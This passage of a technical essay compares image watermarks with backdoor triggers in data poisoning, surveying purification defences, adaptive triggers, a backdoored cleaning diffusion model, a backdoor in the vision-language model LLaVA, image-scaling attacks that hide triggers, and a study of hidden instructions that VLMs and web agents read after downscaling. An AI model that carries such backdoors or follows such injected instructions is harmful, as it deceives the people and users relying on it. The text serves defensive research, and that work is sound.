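| SemPurify | 0.51 | 16 years |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 33 years |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 387 years |
| DataElixir | 15.3 | 485 years |

A thousand processors could clean a billion images in about six days with SemPurify, but would need almost six months with DataElixir. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) calls diffusion models impractical for large training pipelines because of this slowness. It instead uses a network that describes an image with entries from a fixed, learned codebook. This resembles JPEG's rounding, except that the permitted values come from training on images. According to the paper, small poisoned changes should disappear when the network chooses the nearest entry.

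### Triggers designed for the defence

A cleaning method that removes most triggers may still fail against an attacker who expects it. In the 2021 experiments on frequency triggers, JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate almost to zero. When the attacker also trained the model on compressed copies, the rate stayed above 80%, even at compression levels that reduced the model's clean accuracy by 10%.

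Yang and colleagues tested a defence that deletes an image's highest frequencies. It suppressed their finest checkerboard, but a coarser one survived much better. They concluded that such defences exploit one choice of frequency without fixing the underlying vulnerability. Similarly, *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) places its trigger where denoising and compression change an image least.

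Zhou and colleagues tested DataElixir against an attacker who knows about it and hopes the model will learn whatever trace of the trigger remains after cleaning. The attacker puts the test images through the same cleaning so that they contain the same trace. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time.

The results were much more worrying in another test, where they trained the diffusion model on images that contained the patch trigger. The defence still caught 85% of the poisoned images, but the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. The diffusion model had probably learned that the patch was a normal part of a picture and redrew it, though it still removed other triggers. A curator runs this risk when training a purifier on the same unchecked web images that it is supposed to clean.

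An attacker can also tamper with the purifier. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) planted a backdoor in a diffusion model used to clean images. The triggered images were harmless when an untampered diffusion model cleaned them, but when the backdoored model cleaned them, the classifier gave the attacker's label 77.2% of the time on CIFAR-100.

Cleaning methods need separate tests on language models that accept images. *BadToken* (2025) applied ZIP to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, and found that it weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. Patch triggers were especially hard to remove because enough of the pattern could reappear when ZIP restored the picture.

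### What a dataset curator can expect

Ordinary recompression takes little compute and disables many faint triggers that depend on fine detail. Resizing large photographs to a few hundred pixels has a similar effect and can also shrink small patches until a model can't learn them. Either method is unlikely to remove broad patterns, colour shifts, large patches or objects.

Regeneration removes a wider range of triggers, and on small research datasets it can do this with little loss of accuracy. It makes the most sense for small, valuable datasets or for images that another check has flagged. It also erases many of the invisible watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures, so a curator who wants that information should read the watermarks before regenerating the images.

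None of these operations corrects a false label or caption. However, a curator can find suspicious labels by comparing a model's predictions before and after cleaning, as DataElixir does. This is useful even if the curator then discards the regenerated images.

Other checks look for poisoned images using a trained network's activations, which are its internal responses to each image. Activation clustering looks for separate groups of activations within a class, and spectral signatures look for images whose activations stand out along an unusual direction. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, activation clustering did no better than chance, flagging 49% of poisoned images and 49% of clean ones. Spectral signatures flagged 61% of poisoned images and 7% of clean ones.

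A check that finds nearly all the poisoned images may still leave enough to implant a backdoor. Spectral signatures caught 98% of the 5,000 images with a blended trigger, leaving about 100. The attack still succeeded 57% of the time against a model trained on the remaining data.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* therefore recommends combining purification with spectral scans, audits of a network's internal representations and training methods that resist poisoning. The finished model also needs testing. Some methods search for a small change that pushes many images towards the same label, then retrain the model to ignore that change. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) warns that such repairs depend heavily on suitable clean data, so a curator should set aside some images from a trusted source before the rest of the collection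 arrives.

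## Where does the comparison between watermarks and triggers break down?

In watermarking, the person who designs the detector wants the mark to last. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to detect the trigger during training, and the person who runs the model would prefer the trigger to fail. Compression and rotation affect pixels the same way in both cases, but a signal that survives them may still not work as a trigger, and some triggers can work after damage that would ruin a watermark.

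### A mark that needs its key

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a watermark that the paper's own detector finds easily but an ordinary classifier can't learn to detect. A diffusion model starts each picture from random noise, in this case 16,384 numbers. The watermark sets the signs of these numbers to satisfy most of a large set of secret rules, each involving three of the signs.

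A simplified rule might require the product of three particular signs to be positive. Each sign is still positive half the time, and any two of them look unrelated, so someone can find the pattern only by checking the right three together, out of about 730 billion possible sets. The detector estimates the starting noise from the finished picture and uses the key to count how many rules hold. In an unmarked picture, about half would hold by chance.

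Gunn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate 7,500 marked images from 7,500 unmarked ones. The network eventually memorised the training images but scored 50% on new ones, the same as guessing. Their detector still found 94% of the marks after JPEG compression at quality 20, with false alarms limited to 1%. This robust watermark would probably be useless as a trigger for such a classifier.

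The mark is less secret than its designers intended. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a version with a public key for embedding and a secret key for detection. They could detect watermarks without the secret key, in one case with only about four million operations. But their attacks were designed for this particular code, so the results are weak evidence of what a classifier would discover through ordinary training.

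The comparison holds up better for other watermarks. The same ResNet-18 learned to detect every other scheme that Gunn and colleagues tested, with perfect accuracy on new images. A learned detector can usually replace the designed one, at least on unprocessed images, unless the designer deliberately made the mark look random.

Gunn and colleagues let the user choose a maximum false-alarm rate and proved that their watermark detector stays below it. A learned detector does not come with a known rate. For example, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted a backdoor. The classifier responds to any feature that predicts the label well, whether or not an attacker put it there.

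### What the embedder knows

Side information is knowledge that a sender has and a receiver lacks. Cox, Miller and McKellips (1999), in *Watermarking as Communications with Side Information*, pointed out that a watermark embedder knows the cover image, which is a major source of interference for a blind detector. The embedder can therefore adjust the mark to each image.

Suppose a correlation detector requires a score of 60, and two cover images score −40 and 50 before marking. The embedder can add 100 to the first score and only 10 to the second, so both images pass and the second changes much less.

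A data poisoner also has the cover images but can't calculate these scores, because the detector doesn't exist until training ends. Adjusting the trigger this way could backfire, since the second image would give the network very little to learn from. Likewise, rounding coefficients to Chen and Wornell's grids helps only if the detector measures distances to those grids.

Attackers can partly make up for this by training a substitute for the victim's model and using it to design the trigger. Yang and colleagues list several attacks that do so. They designed their own checkerboard trigger without a substitute model, assuming only that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. The trigger reached its 95.7% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images out of 50,000. A poisoner can manage with less side information than an embedder because the network adapts to the trigger during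 training.

### A trigger can change if it changes the same way twice

A watermark detector has to recover the bits the embedder wrote, whereas a trigger only has to look similar in training and in use. In the earlier example of Chen and Wornell's method, JPEG compression with a rounding step of 40 changed a coefficient from 96 to 80, so the detector read the wrong bit.

Suppose an attacker sets this coefficient to 96 in every poisoned image, while in clean images it is usually close to zero. If the images are compressed the same way before training and before use, the coefficient becomes 80 both times. The classifier can learn that 80 predicts the attacker's label, so a change that reversed a watermark's message does not harm the backdoor.

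If only the test image is compressed, the classifier learns to respond to a value of 96 but receives 80, which may or may not be close enough. If the rounding step is 200 in both cases, 96 rounds to zero, the same value as in the clean images, so the classifier has no difference to learn from.

In general, if $T$ is the processing, a watermark with detector $D$ needs

$$D(T(\tilde{I})) = W$$

where $\tilde{I}$ is the marked image and $W$ is the original message. A trigger needs only a difference between $T(\tilde{I})$ and $T(I)$ that the classifier can learn, where $I$ is the clean image. This may help to explain WaNet's contradictory results under JPEG, since only one of the two studies had compressed the training images.

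A backdoor can also tolerate some mismatch. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured how a patch changed a network's internal representation of an image on average. They then moved the representations of clean images in the same direction. Moving them by 60% of the average change was enough to give the attacker's label a probability of about 90%.

A backdoored classifier learns what its trigger looks like after processing. It differs most from older watermarks, whose detectors never adapt. The difference is smaller for neural watermarks, because their decoders also learn what a mark looks like after processing. It also shrinks when a defender applies processing that was absent from the classifier's training, because the classifier, like an older detector, has not adapted to it.

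### One bit and many examples

Most triggers convey only one bit, which determines whether the model produces the attacker's chosen output. Payload limits, a major constraint in watermarking, therefore rarely matter for triggers.

In the spread-spectrum example, a mark one tenth the size of the noise needed 2,500 coefficients for reliable detection. If every bit of a 100-bit message had its own coefficients, the message would need 250,000. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so there is plenty of room for the single bit but not for the message. (Error-correcting codes reduce the number needed for the message, but it remains much larger than for one bit.)

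Gunn and colleagues found a smaller difference in practice. Their watermark could carry 512 bits robustly, and about 2,500 if nobody tried to remove it. Even with 512 bits, reading the message was slightly less robust than detecting the watermark.

An attacker also repeats the same bit in many training images. Averaging 100 of these images would leave the pattern unchanged but reduce unrelated variation tenfold, by the same arithmetic as for spread spectrum. More examples should also make the common pattern easier for a classifier to learn, although it doesn't simply average its training images. Repetition doesn't strengthen the trigger in the test image, so that trigger still has to survive processing on its own.

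Khaddaj and colleagues defined a feature's strength in terms of the number of examples. If $g(k)$ is the model's average performance on images with the feature when $k$ training images contain it, the strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A watermark's capacity depends on how much information fits in one image, whereas a training image's effect on a model depends on how common its content is in the training data. One more photograph of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve the model's performance on that breed, while one more photograph containing grass changes very little.

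Watermark designers treat repetition mainly as a security risk. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski warned that someone with many images marked under the same key could average them to estimate the mark. To prevent this, they made the key depend partly on each image. Something much like this averaging helps a classifier learn a trigger, so a poisoner can't vary the trigger completely from image to image.

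Capacity can matter again if the attacker wants several outputs, as with Poison Ink's ten colours, because the classifier has to tell the triggers apart.

### Learning the trigger instead of the picture

A trigger can reach the model undamaged and still fail because the model can fit the training labels without learning it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by adding the visible BadNets patch only to images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so every label was correct. Even when a quarter of the class's images carried the patch, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

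The usual training loss explains why. Each training step pushes up the score of an image's label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that label. For a picture of a bird labelled "bird", $p$ might be 0.99 from the bird alone, so $1-p$ is 0.01. If the attacker labels a picture of a cat "bird", $p$ might be 0.01, so $1-p$ is 0.99. The second image therefore pushes the model 99 times as hard to associate something in the image with "bird", and the patch is the obvious candidate.

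Turner and colleagues confirmed that their attack worked much better when the poisoned images were harder to recognise from their ordinary content, though people would still consider the labels correct. Changing the labels achieves the same thing more directly, but *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) notes that the resulting strong connection between trigger and label can produce abnormally large activations, which make the backdoor easier to detect.

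Yang and colleagues separate how to build a distinctive pattern from whether the network will learn it. Their formula for distinctiveness can favour unusual colour patterns, but they changed only brightness because they doubted that colour would be a stable cue for every type of network. A pattern can also survive image editing without being learned well, as with VINE, whose watermark withstood editing but made a poor trigger.

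The cover image acts as noise in blind watermark detection, and a detector can reduce that noise by combining more coefficients. In a correctly labelled training image, however, a recognisable bird makes the trigger unnecessary, because the model can learn the label from the bird. The comparison works best when the attacker changes the labels, because the ordinary content then no longer explains them and the trigger's survival becomes more important.

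### Who defends the signal

A watermark's owner has to protect the detector from people who want to remove the mark. Some of them may be able to submit images to the detector and learn about the mark from its answers. Venkatesan and Jakubowski defended against this by calculating the correlation over many random subsets of the coefficients and reporting the median.

In the tests, each subset contained 1.25% of the marked coefficients. If an attacker correctly guesses the signs of ten coefficients and exaggerates those coefficients, about 88% of the subsets are unaffected because they contain none of the ten. The average correlation can therefore rise far enough to confirm the guess while the median hardly moves. Guessing 32 signs by trial and error could take 4.3 billion queries, or nearly 14 years at a tenth of a second each.

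Someone defending against a backdoor trigger wants the model to fail to detect it. This defender doesn't know the trigger's pattern but often has the training images and the model, which a watermark remover usually lacks.

Turner and colleagues showed that having the images can help detect poisoning. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to look for suspicious labels among 50,000 others, 100 of which carried a trigger and usually a false label. The 300 images that fitted their labels worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. About 80 poisoned images remained, and this check is much less useful when the attacker leaves the labels correct.

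*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that searching a trained model for a small pattern that changes its labels often raises false alarms by finding natural features, such as the eyes and beak of a junco (a small bird). Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They used hats as triggers in correctly labelled pictures of cats that could pass for ordinary photographs. Their defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset and removes the images that contain it.

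According to Abad and colleagues, finding any pattern that activates the backdoor may be enough to detect it, but removing the backdoor is harder. On CIFAR-10, a repair method called BAN reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%. New patterns, optimised separately for each image, still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor remained, because optimised changes can often push an ordinary network towards a chosen label too. Abad and colleagues guided their search along the direction associated with the backdoor, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out this alternative.

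An image operation changes the pixels in the same way whether an attacker or a defender applies it. An operation that attackers use to remove watermarks may therefore also remove triggers, so research on watermark removal is useful to defenders. That research doesn't cover defenders' other options, such as inspecting labels or retraining the detector.

### Resizing can create a signal

Processing can create a signal as well as weaken, move or remove one. Xiao and colleagues found that someone can alter an image so that it looks normal at full size but shows different content after software shrinks it.

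Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to scaling methods that ignore most of the original pixels. If software reduces each side of an image by a factor $\beta$ and combines pixels over a width of $\sigma$, the share of pixels it uses is at most

$$r \leq \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies single pixels, so $\sigma$ is 1. Shrinking each side to a quarter of its length uses only one pixel in 16. Anyone who controls those pixels can determine the whole smaller image and leave the rest of the original unchanged.

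Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, found that an image-scaling attack can hide a trigger from people who inspect the full-size training images. The trigger appeared when software shrank the images from 256 to 32 pixels wide, and the backdoor worked as well as one with a visible trigger. The attacker had to know the scaling method and the model's input size. A dataset curator's inspection should therefore include the images exactly as the model will receive them.

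Scaling methods that use every pixel are a simple defence. Area scaling replaces each block of pixels with its average. If one pixel in a block of 16 is 80 brightness levels too high, nearest-neighbour scaling may copy the full error of 80, but area scaling reduces it to 5. The Pillow imaging library widens most of its scaling filters as the reduction increases, which has a similar effect. In one study, the 36 participants always noticed the hidden content when the attack targeted Pillow's bilinear or bicubic scaling. With the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow tested in 2020, they missed most of it when the reduction was more than fivefold.

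Quiring and colleagues also proposed replacing each vulnerable pixel with the median of its neighbours before scaling. To control the result, an attacker would have to change about half the pixels around each vulnerable one, and changing that many would usually be visible. However, this repair takes longer the more the image is shrunk.

Prevention stops the hidden trigger from appearing but doesn't show the curator that somebody tampered with the dataset. Quiring and Rieck found that early detection methods, which compared whole images before and after scaling, missed small triggers. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) later introduced methods that performed well even when the manipulation affected only a small part of the image.

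These defences address scaling but not weaknesses in the model itself. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most scaling defences were ineffective against an attack that exploited both. The problem also extends beyond backdoors. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made images containing instructions that vision-language models could not read at 512 by 512 pixels but could read after shrinking. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models. Web agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than before, but only about 4% of tests led to harmful behaviour.

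Watermarking theory can account for this effect, which is called aliasing in signal processing. When software skips pixels without smoothing the image first, fine detail can reappear as a coarser pattern. The earlier prediction that shrinking removes the highest frequencies depends on the software smoothing first. Area scaling largely does this, so it also makes the watermarking predictions about resizing more reliable.
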